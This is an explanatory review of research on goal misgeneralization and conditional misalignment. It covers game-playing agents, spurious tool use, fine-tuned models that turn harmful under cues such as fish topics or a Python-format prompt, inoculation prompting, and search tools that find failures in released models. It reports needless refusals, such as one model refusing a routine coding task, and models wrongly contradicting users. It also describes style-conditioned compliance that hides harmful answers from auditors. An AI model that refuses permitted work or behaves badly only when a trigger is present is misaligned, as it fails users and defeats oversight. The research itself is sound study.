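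At first, the agent moved at random and rarely chopped a tree, so trees were plentiful and chopping faster always brought more reward. When it became skilful, it usually cut down every tree and then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Shah and colleagues interpret the agent as pursuing the goal "chop trees as fast as possible". Because the agent eventually corrected itself, this is hard to distinguish from ordinary trial-and-error learning. But in a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent never recovered.

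### Partners and opponents

The agent that followed its partner round the coloured spheres came from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), in which the Cultural General Intelligence Team wanted to train agents that could learn by watching others. The agent gained a point for visiting the next sphere in the correct order and lost a point for visiting a wrong one. The order changed from episode to episode, and nobody told the agent what it was.

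With n spheres, the chance of guessing a correct order is 2/(n − 1)!, because the agent may follow the order in either direction. With five spheres, the chance is one in 12, so following the expert partner was much more efficient than guessing. The expert sometimes disappeared during an episode, which taught the agent to remember the route.

The agent never received a reward for the act of following, but its partner always knew the correct order, so training did not teach the agent when to stop following. Shah and colleagues tested it with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong next sphere. In the game, the first sphere always earns a point, and each wrong one after that loses a point, so an agent that followed the anti-expert to ten spheres would score −8. The agent kept following even though it observed its losses. Shah and colleagues chose their published videos of this behaviour at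 random, so it does not appear to be rare.

Shah and colleagues say they found this case "in the wild", because nobody had trained the agent to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. It is therefore better evidence than CoinRun that the problem can arise without being planned. The team wanted the agent to learn from its partner and trained the network to predict where the partner was, which encouraged it to pay attention to the partner. The incidental feature was the partner's reliability, which the team left fixed by accident, rather than the partner itself.

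Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their other examples were designed to produce the failure and so provide little evidence about how likely it is. Langosco and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation. They show that an agent can remain competent while pursuing a different target, but they used small networks in simple games, and the researchers chose which features to fix. A better estimate would require varying many fixed features of ordinary training environments and counting how often a wrong goal appears, which Shah and colleagues suggest as future work.

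According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), an agent trained on the Atari game Pong uses the position of the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball. The computer opponent follows the ball, so their heights are highly correlated.

This can leave an agent with no skill against other opponents. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), agents trained against a program that always tracked the ball frequently scored the 21 points needed to win. Against a human, or a program that tracked the ball only when it was approaching, they did no better than random play. These agents probably had the right goal but relied on the wrong cue to pursue it. This was a capability failure because they lost their skill when the cue became unreliable, unlike the agent with the anti-expert, which still moved skilfully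 from sphere to sphere.

### Training on one goal after another

In most of these experiments, researchers trained each agent on a single task. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how agents behave after training on two tasks in sequence, and whether that behaviour can be predicted from the sequence. They were interested partly because developers train the most advanced AI systems in several stages.

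The agents moved through random mazes of 8 × 8 squares. Each agent gained one point for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lost a tenth of a point for each step that did not reach it. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. The researchers trained one agent on each goal, then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second goal. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. They trained another 190 agents with a *distractor*, an object that had no effect on the reward, in at least one stage.

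Brown and Young then tested all 298 agents in mazes that contained two objects and recorded which one the agent reached first, if any. The tests included one new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent ran 100 episodes per pair, or about 8.2 million episodes across all agents. Neither object was designated as the correct choice, so the experiment shows how goals generalize without classifying each result as a success or a failure.

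They first tested whether each agent's choices were consistent. They scored every object with the Elo system, best known for ranking chess players. An agent should choose an object about 76 percent of the time over one that scores 200 points lower. Scores based on three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted its preference in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, although nothing in training required this. A coherent ranking is consistent with the agents having goals, but a network that merely responds strongly to crosses and weakly to red things would also produce one.

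Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, the opposite of what the test with the yellow gem seemed to show. Of all the features, crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But the relative influence of shape and colour varied with the object used in training. An agent trained to reach a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained to reach a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.

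Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also affected what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Psychologists call a similar effect *blocking*. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a sound later added to the light.

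Brown and Young built a mathematical model to predict these effects. It assigns a value to each colour and each shape, and an object's value is the sum of the two. If objects a and b have values v(a) and v(b), the predicted probability that the agent reaches a first is e^v(a) / (e^v(a) + e^v(b) + 1). The 1 stands for the possibility that it reaches neither.

The model then simulates training. In each stage without a distractor, it raises the values of the goal's features until the goal as a whole reaches a target value (about 1.43 in the fitted model). A table of numbers, the *saliency matrix*, determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others.

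A simplified version of the model shows why the order of training can matter. Suppose all features start at zero, gain value equally quickly and don't affect one another. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 0.72 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, the new goal already has a value of 0.72 because it is red. Red and cross each gain half of the remaining 0.72.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
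|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The shape from the first stage ends up with twice the value of the shape from the second. If the two goals share no features, the second stage starts from zero and the order makes no difference. The real agents showed the same pattern. Reversing the stages could greatly change their preferences when the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect otherwise.

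The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with versions missing some of its parts. They measured error by *KL divergence*, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly.

| Model | Error | Preferred object predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 87.1% |
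| Ignores effects of one feature on another | 0.177 | 84.2% |
| Ignores all but the last stage | 0.204 | 77.3% |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | – |

The percentages exclude near ties. When the researchers also excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the full model's accuracy fell to 79.0 percent. These figures come from the data used to fit the model, but overfitting doesn't seem to be a serious problem. When the researchers held out a quarter of the training sequences at a time, the average error on those sequences was 0.153.

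No model of this general type could achieve an error below 0.092, and reaching that limit would require separate scores for every agent and object. The full model closes almost four fifths of the gap between uniform guessing and that limit. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the behaviour of agents with two stages, with an error of 0.185 compared with 0.378 for uniform guessing.

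The comparison between models shows that ignoring the first stage of training makes the predictions much worse. The order of the stages matters much less overall. Brown and Young suggest that order effects are real but account for only a small part of the variation, and that their model may not capture them fully.

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the random seed alone could change which object an agent preferred. A difference between two individual agents, such as the one trained on a red cross and the one trained on a red diamond, may therefore be partly due to chance. The averages over many sequences are more reliable. All the agents used the same algorithm and the same type of network, with 4.8 million parameters, and their goals were easy to divide into a colour and a shape. In the model, an object's value is the sum of its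 features' values, an assumption that may not hold for goals that cannot be divided this way.

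## Training experiments with language models

The game-playing agents were small networks trained only on a few simple games. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that such examples are weak evidence about more capable systems. A simple agent may learn to collect keys and neglect the chests they open, but any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake. When Thorstad suggested hoarding keys to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it replied that this would be counterproductive because the game gives points for opened chests. Thorstad also expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations.

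Thorstad accepts that goals may misgeneralize to some degree, but mainly concludes that no known example comes close to an AI system seeking catastrophic amounts of power. Training experiments with language models don't challenge that conclusion. They do test whether understanding what the designers meant leads to acting on it, which is one step of the argument. GPT-4o was commenting on a game described to it, and had not been trained in a world where collecting keys was always rewarded.

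*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model acting in a small grid world. In one version, the model had to collect a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal, and it succeeded every time. Other versions contained an object that resembled a goal but had no function, and this object systematically influenced what the model did. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the task in the prompt.

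In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model in the example asked the user for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", although the prompt told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. Every example had included questions to the user, and Gopher behaved as if it had to ask at least one. The case is mainly of historical interest, because Gopher is long out of date and the examples appeared only in its prompt and did not change its parameters.

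More recent experiments change the model's parameters. In most training experiments, researchers plant the cue themselves so that they know which cue accompanied success and can remove it. Researchers have also found unintended cues in commercial models.

### Needless searches

Language models often work with tools, such as web search or a program that runs Python code. Developers train the models with reinforcement learning to decide when to use each tool. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an irrelevant tag could influence that decision.

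They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual questions, for which a web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which Python is useful. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In each training run, the researchers attached one tag to every question of one kind and left the other kind unchanged. Three of the tags had some association with searching:

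- a line that gave the question's source as WEB_INDEX_742;
- the word REFERENCE in brackets;
- an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags, a format common in systems that answer from retrieved documents.

After training the model on the factual questions with these tags, the researchers ran a counterfactual test by giving it each mathematics problem twice, once with the tag and once without. They used new problems from the same source as the training problems, and problems from GSM8K, a separate source.

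| Tag | Test problems | Searches with tag | Searches without tag | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | Same source | 22.6% | 2.7% | 19.9 |
| Web index | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 39.2 |
| Reference | Same source | 9.5% | 1.8% | 7.7 |
| Reference | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 20.1 |
| Answer format | Same source | 23.4% | 1.7% | 21.7 |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 9.5 |

When the researchers trained the model without tags, adding one during testing raised searches by at most 1.8 points. The tags therefore had little effect until training linked them to searching.

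A test that checked only the final answers would have missed much of this behavior. With the web-index tag, the model searched on 40 percent of the GSM8K problems but still solved 83.0 percent, compared with 84.4 percent without the tag. The answer-format tag reduced accuracy more, from 93.4 to 81.6 percent. This drop is larger than the share of problems on which the model searched with this tag, so the searches probably don't explain all of it.

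Yang and colleagues then ran the reverse experiment, attaching tags associated with code, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, to the mathematics problems and looking for needless Python calls on factual questions. They found no comparable effect. The largest rise in needless calls was 5.2 points, on factual questions from the training source, and the same tag raised them by 4.1 points in a model trained without tags.

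The researchers' explanation is that a tag attaches to a tool only if the model learns to use the tool well. Over the 30 training steps, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45 and 50 percent. If the explanation is right, more capable models may be more prone to such shortcuts, which is the opposite of what Thorstad expects. But the comparison involves only two tools, which differ in other ways, and the researchers trained one model per condition. The flat mathematics scores may also mean that calling Python earned little extra reward, so training did little to encourage it.

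The code tags might also have failed because they were poor cues, so the researchers swapped the tags to check. Search tags on the mathematics problems produced no meaningful rise in needless Python calls, as the competence explanation predicts. Code tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search well, so the tag's meaning also mattered. Language models learn from ordinary text that a web index is related to searching, and this knowledge seems to have made the shortcut easier to learn.

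The shortcut also depended on how reliably the tag predicted the kind of question. When all the training examples with the answer-format tag were factual questions, the tag raised searches on new problems from the training source by 21.7 points. The increase was 12.1 points when 90 percent were factual and 11.7 points at 80 percent. It disappeared at 70 percent and was no more than 2.1 points at 60 or 50 percent. This supports Thorstad's point about varied training, provided that the training includes enough cases that separate the cue from the task. The experiment used one tag and one run per setting, so it doesn't establish where the threshold lies in general.

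To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues subtracted half a point for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. A call counted as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it. After this training, the tags raised searches by no more than 0.3 points, with no consistent loss of accuracy. The published results cover mathematics problems, on which a model that never searches does well, so they don't show whether the model still searched when it needed to.

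The needless search looks like a conditional behaviour rather than a goal. The tag only added a step, and the model still worked on the mathematics problem and usually solved it. The original reward did not penalize this step, so the model often lost nothing by taking it. By contrast, the agent that followed its partner round the coloured spheres kept losing reward.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a reinforcement learning experiment in which models received harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. The models learned to decide whether to comply based on the style rather than any principle of safety. A user who writes casually could therefore get harmful answers even if an auditor who writes formally saw only refusals.

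### Models that misbehave in familiar contexts

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. They *fine-tuned* finished models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) on computer code with security flaws. The models then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

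Developers can dilute bad training examples with harmless ones, and the resulting models do well on the usual tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the bad behaviour may still appear when a prompt resembles the training context. The experiments show that an incidental feature, the setting in which the bad examples appeared, can come to control the behaviour. This is not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the bad examples are themselves incorrect feedback.

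In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later GPT-4.1, on recipes. Every recipe for a fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. The poisonous recipes made up 10, 20 or 30 percent of the data. The researchers then asked the models eight open questions in two versions, an ordinary one and one related to fish or the sea, and collected 100 answers to each.

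No model gave a misaligned answer to an ordinary question. GPT-4o trained with 20 percent poisonous recipes gave misaligned answers 4.3 percent of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 8.7 percent when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 1.4 percent when asked whom to invite to a seafood dinner party. None of these questions is about recipes, so the models had learned something broader than putting poison in fish dishes.

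The effect was larger in an experiment that trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, telling the model to write its answer as a string of text in Python. Without this prompt, the average rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1, even when 90 percent of the training data was insecure code. With the prompt, the rate was 22.3 percent for GPT-4o and 31.2 percent for GPT-4.1 when insecure code made up 20 percent of the data, and 25.0 and 43.3 percent when it made up 90 percent.

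After fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code alone, the researchers trained it on 10,000 helpful conversations, which removed most of the problem. The rate with the Python format fell to 0.41 percent, still about ten times the rate without it. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would probably have missed what remained.

Giving a legitimate reason for requesting insecure code did not fully prevent misalignment either. Betley and colleagues had found no general misalignment in models trained on insecure code that the user requested for teaching purposes. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the question, like the training requests, mentioned preparing a class. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3 percent.

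Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can fit bad examples by changing either how the model behaves in general or how it behaves when certain features are present. Harmless examples counteract the general change, because they show the model behaving well in other contexts. They do little to counteract a change that applies only to prompts about fish or code, since few or none of the harmless examples have those features.

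In these experiments, the cue changed what the model did with its knowledge, which is evidence that understanding alone does not keep incidental features out of a learned goal. A model that gives sensible answers to a bored driver evidently has the knowledge to answer a bored angler, and the fish-trained GPT-4o scored as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness.

### When a remedy becomes a cue

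When developers cannot remove every bad example from their data, *inoculation prompting* can limit what a model learns from those that remain. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, then leave it out when they use the model. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompts. When the instruction was removed, the model used capitals but still answered in English.

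The instruction works because it leaves the model with less to learn. Wichers and colleagues sketch this with a simple formula:

change in ordinary use = k × (level in the training data − level the instruction already produces)

The levels measure how strongly the behaviour appears, and k is the share of the learned change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose the behaviour has a level of 90 in the training data and 10 in the original model. Ordinary training would raise the model to 90. If the instruction alone brings the original model to 80, training with the instruction only adds 10. With k at 0.9, the level without the instruction rises by 9, from 10 to 19.

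The researchers tested the method on an incidental feature, whether a restaurant review mentioned ambiance. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. For the inoculated models, the training prompts included a statement that reviews in the ambiance category have higher scores.

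The best of six such instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Instructions about an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, worked much less well, so the benefit did not come just from using different prompts in training and testing. The instructions that made the original model rely most on ambiance also tended to protect it best (a correlation of 0.90). But someone has to identify the incidental feature before writing the instruction. The inoculated model also relied on ambiance more than an ordinary one when the test prompt included an instruction to do so.

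The formula suggests this weakness because it is based on the assumption that training brings the model to the level in the data (90 in the example) whenever the instruction is present. The behaviour remains but now depends on the prompt.

Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts much more innocent than an explicit request can also bring the behaviour back, which makes the problem more serious. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, the system prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also led to misaligned answers. This second prompt had no such effect on the original model or on a model trained on secure code.

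In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format, which the researchers also used in the tests. A model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of answers. The researchers then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In tests without a system prompt, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1 percent of answers.

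With the training prompt back in place, the rate was close to 100 percent. The researchers left out one model in which inoculation had failed. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. Results varied between training runs, from 0 to 90 percent for the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!". With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the wording was very close to the original. These differences make it hard to predict which prompts will act as cues. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that similar wording only partly predicts which prompts bring the behaviour back. Prompts are more likely to do so if they produce internal activity in the model similar to that produced by the inoculation prompt.

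A fixed prompt used throughout training, even an arbitrary one, can cause a model to show what it learned only when that prompt is present. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) calls this *conditionalization* and warns that it can make inoculation prompting look better than it is. The behaviour that the developers wanted can also become limited to the prompt. Riché and Warncke found that rephrasing the inoculation prompt reduces the problem.

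The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for them. Under the same prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions in 21.6 percent of cases when another model had written the wrong answers, and in 11.6 percent when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning had no effect. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4 percent after ordinary training and 3.1 percent when the training answers included written reasoning. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, often with reasoning, so inoculation may leave a weaker cue there, but the researchers did not test this directly.

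In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to using one prompt for all the training examples. They instead use the inoculation prompt only for examples that contain the unwanted behaviour, and divide the good examples about equally among neutral prompts, unrelated statements, prompts with the opposite meaning and direct negations of the inoculation prompt. The model therefore sees good behaviour alongside many of the prompts that might otherwise cue the unwanted behaviour.

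Another possible repair is *consistency training*. In one version, researchers record a model's answer to a plain prompt, then train the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contains the cue. Gautam and Shah (2026) report in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* that this reduces the misalignment that remains after inoculation.

Consistency training may not help with every incidental feature. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tried seven kinds of consistency training on models with different planted faults, including reliance on ambiance in restaurant reviews. The methods generally reduced emergent misalignment but had almost no overall effect on the ambiance problem. They also made models more likely to agree with users' wrong answers. Agreement between a model's answers doesn't show whether they are right or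 which feature the model should have used.

### Good behaviour in the wrong context

Removing bad examples would not prevent every failure of this kind. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on advice that was right in one setting and tested them in another where similar advice would be wrong. For example, they taught a model to recommend that researchers keep their data so that others could check the results, then asked it what a mobile app should do with its users' personal data.

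Researchers created 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions for each of three subjects and fine-tuned four small open models. Another language model scored the answers.

| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned before training | Misaligned after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping or sharing research data and code | Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
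| Describing dangerous acts by animals or soldiers | Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The ranges cover the four models. Training on one subject usually had little effect on the other two. Scores on three general tests of alignment hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests could easily miss the problem.

With the fish recipes, models learned to tie bad behaviour to a context that should not have mattered, whereas the models in these experiments failed to tie good behaviour to a context that did matter. Every training question about keeping data concerned research, so both "recommend keeping research data" and "recommend keeping data" fitted the examples.

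Bakman and colleagues also told the models, before each question, that appropriate behaviour depends on context and that they should distinguish carefully between contexts. This reminder lowered the rate of misaligned answers by up to 6 points on the privacy questions, but sometimes raised it on the other subjects. Including examples of good answers from the test subject in the prompt nearly eliminated misaligned answers, except for one model on gender equality. The models could therefore give good answers without further training, which satisfies Shah and colleagues' capability condition, but the general reminder was not enough to make them do so.

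Mixing up to 4,000 general safety examples into the training data did not reliably reduce the privacy errors, but as few as 50 good answers to privacy questions brought the errors down to the original rate. Like inoculation, this method requires developers to know where the failure will occur.

According to the researchers, the transfer happens because the models represent the two kinds of question similarly. A simplified network layer multiplies a question's representation h by a table of weights W to produce the output hW. If training changes the weights by ΔW, the output changes by hΔW, so the outputs for two questions with similar representations change in similar ways, even if only one was in the training data. To test this, the researchers made the training questions' representations less like those of the test questions during fine-tuning. In most cases this substantially reduced the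 misaligned answers, although the models learned the training answers slightly less well.

Because the researchers designed the test questions to resemble the training questions, the rates don't measure how common such errors are in practice. They also trained models on 391 examples from an existing dataset, Dolly, selected because they involved choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid because it might get a flat tire. These models were more likely to discriminate between groups of people than models trained on 391 random examples from the same dataset. This shows that ordinary data can have the effect, at least when someone has selected the relevant examples.

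### Choosing among policies

Training may also produce a bad result by selecting a policy the model already contains. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models to show how this could happen.

The researchers first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on a mixture of two policies for answering multiple-choice questions. Each question was labelled A or B. The Alice policy answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and the Bob policy did the reverse. Every answer began with the policy's name, so the researchers could see which one the model was following. After this stage, the model used each policy about half the time.

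They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 percent to zero on questions labelled B. The questions under the two labels were identical, so the fall was not due to a loss of skill. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model answered as Bob and stopped answering questions labelled A.

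A simple model of training explains the selection. Let each policy have a weight w, the probability that the language model uses it, and an average reward r. Training pushes the policy up or down with a strength of w × (r − R), where R is the average reward across all policies, weighted by w. Policies that earn less reward than others in training eventually disappear, regardless of how they would have behaved outside it.

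The formula also shows that training can favour one of two policies that do equally well. Suppose two policies with weights of 0.3 and 0.1 both earn a reward of 1 in training, while the rest of the mixture earns nothing. The average reward is 0.4, so the push is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the first policy and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the second. The first policy's lead grows even though both earn the same reward. If the first policy happened to follow an incidental feature, training would favour it simply because the model was already more likely to use it.

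In a version with years as labels, the researchers built policies that answered questions up to a certain year and refused all later ones. Training on questions labelled 2025 and then 2026 improved the model's answers for each of those years, but its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero. Developers who regularly update a model on recent tasks could in principle face the same problem with the next year's tasks.

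These experiments show that a correct reward can make a model worse at a task it could already do, if the competing policies differ outside the training set. The effect also appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels. Because the researchers built the refusals into the models, the experiments don't show that ordinary training creates such policies.

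### Conditional behaviour or goal

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, Gopher's behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question, and that of the model that became Alice with the goal of answering only questions labelled A. But "answer if the label is A" could about as easily be called a rule as a goal. The fish-trained models fit the definition of having a harmful goal less well, because more than nine in ten of their answers to the three questions above were acceptable even with the cue.

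Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as "conditional personas", sets of traits that a cue brings out together. A persona fits the range of bad answers better than a single rule does. Earlier research on emergent misalignment found similar internal features in models trained on different bad datasets, with cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means that two features point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. Bakman and colleagues, however, found that the corresponding features for their three subjects were almost unrelated. Context confusion therefore looks like the transfer of separate behaviours, while emergent misalignment may involve something more general.

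A general tendency to give harmful answers is not necessarily a goal. In most of these tests, the model gave a single answer, so, as with classifiers, the results can't show whether it would persist. A stronger test would give a conditionally misaligned model a task with many steps, add the cue, and block its first harmful action. If the model then tried other routes to the same result only when the cue was present, the cue would be activating a goal.

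## Unintended cues found in released language models

In the training experiments, researchers planted a cue and then removed it. When someone notices odd behaviour in a released model, nobody has planted the cue, so she must first guess what it is. She can change one detail of a prompt at a time, as in a counterfactual test, to see what the behaviour depends on. But she usually can't establish how the model came to depend on it, because companies keep most of their training data secret and she can't retrain the model without the suspected examples.

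Unlike experiments that plant cues, observations of released models can show the problem arising when nobody is trying to produce it. The cause is easiest to identify in open models with published training data and in commercial models whose developers investigate the behaviour themselves.

### Training data in chunks

A language model first learns to predict ordinary text. Its developers then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, using examples of tasks such as writing code, solving mathematics problems and refusing harmful requests. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that these examples come from many separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. A chunk often has its own format and phrasing, and it rarely shows where the behaviour should stop. If most prompts with very formal wording come from a coding dataset,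 the model may learn to write code whenever the wording is formal.

To find such behaviours from outside, Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF, which only needs to send prompts to a model and read the answers. The user describes an unwanted behaviour, such as contradicting someone who is right. SURF then searches for prompts that cause it:

1. It draws up to five features from a long list, such as "the query is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. Each round produces about 360 prompts.
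2. The model under test answers the prompts, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each feature a weight, the total score of the kept prompts that have it.
4. It uses these weights to draw features for the next round, and repeats the process for up to 20 rounds.

For example, a feature found in two kept prompts with scores of 90 and 80 has a weight of 170, while a feature found in only one kept prompt with a score of 75 has a weight of 75. SURF is therefore more than twice as likely to draw the first feature.

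The researchers searched for five unwanted behaviours in six commercial models from late 2025 and in Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. For each search, the table gives the percentage of the 75 final prompts that caused the behaviour.

| Model | Needless refusal | Wrongly contradicting the user | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
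|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

SURF keeps the worst prompts, so these figures show how easily a search can find failures, not how often users encounter them. The list of features came from Tülu 3's training prompts, which may have made that model's failures easier to find.

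Some failures are clear. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with a routine programming task, apparently because the functions had names like "purchaseVoucher", and warned that the request was probably illegal. When a user wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, Opus 4.5 could treat the message as a riddle and answer that the boy was a donkey. Other cases are debatable, such as when Gemini 3 gave a clinical analysis to a user with cancer who was deciding whether to pay for treatment, because the user had asked which choice best fitted a list of principles.

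The failures persisted when the prompts were reworded. The researchers rephrased the top 45 prompts from each search 20 times and collected 100 answers to each version. Except in the mathematics searches, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rephrasing lowered it only slightly. Adding the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

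Haiku 4.5 had particular trouble with sums. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It rejected most sums of small numbers, except those of two equal numbers. Murray and colleagues asked it about 2+5=7 in dozens of ways, 20 times each. Haiku always said no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The researchers found no pattern in which wordings failed, and they could not look for the cause in Anthropic's training data.

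### From the behaviour back to the data

Ai2 published all of Tülu 3's training data, so for this model Murray and colleagues could look for causes. Their second tool, TURF, starts from a bad answer. One language model lists ten features of the answer, and another picks those most responsible for the failure. TURF then finds the 1,000 most similar features among the answers in the training data and counts how many of the corresponding prompts share each prompt feature. The feature of the failing prompt with the highest count is the suspected cue.

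Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested code. Of the 1,000 matches, 831 pointed to prompts with formal and elaborate vocabulary. A single coding dataset contains 85 percent of the about 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in the training data.

A high count suggests a cause but does not prove one, partly because it isn't adjusted for how common the feature is in the data as a whole. The researchers therefore changed the training data in one case. Tülu 3's data include about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that reject the false premise. After training, the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The 250 examples fit both "reject false premises" and "reject questions of this form", and a question about a real invention can show which rule the model learned.

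Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of these examples. Using fewer questions about false inventions, or adding correctly answered questions about real ones, made the models less likely to reject true facts. They still rejected false claims more than 90 percent of the time. The 250 questions were part of a larger dataset, the rest of which taught the model in various ways to push back against users. Leaving out that other data also made the models less likely to reject true facts. A cue's effect can therefore depend on several parts of the training data.

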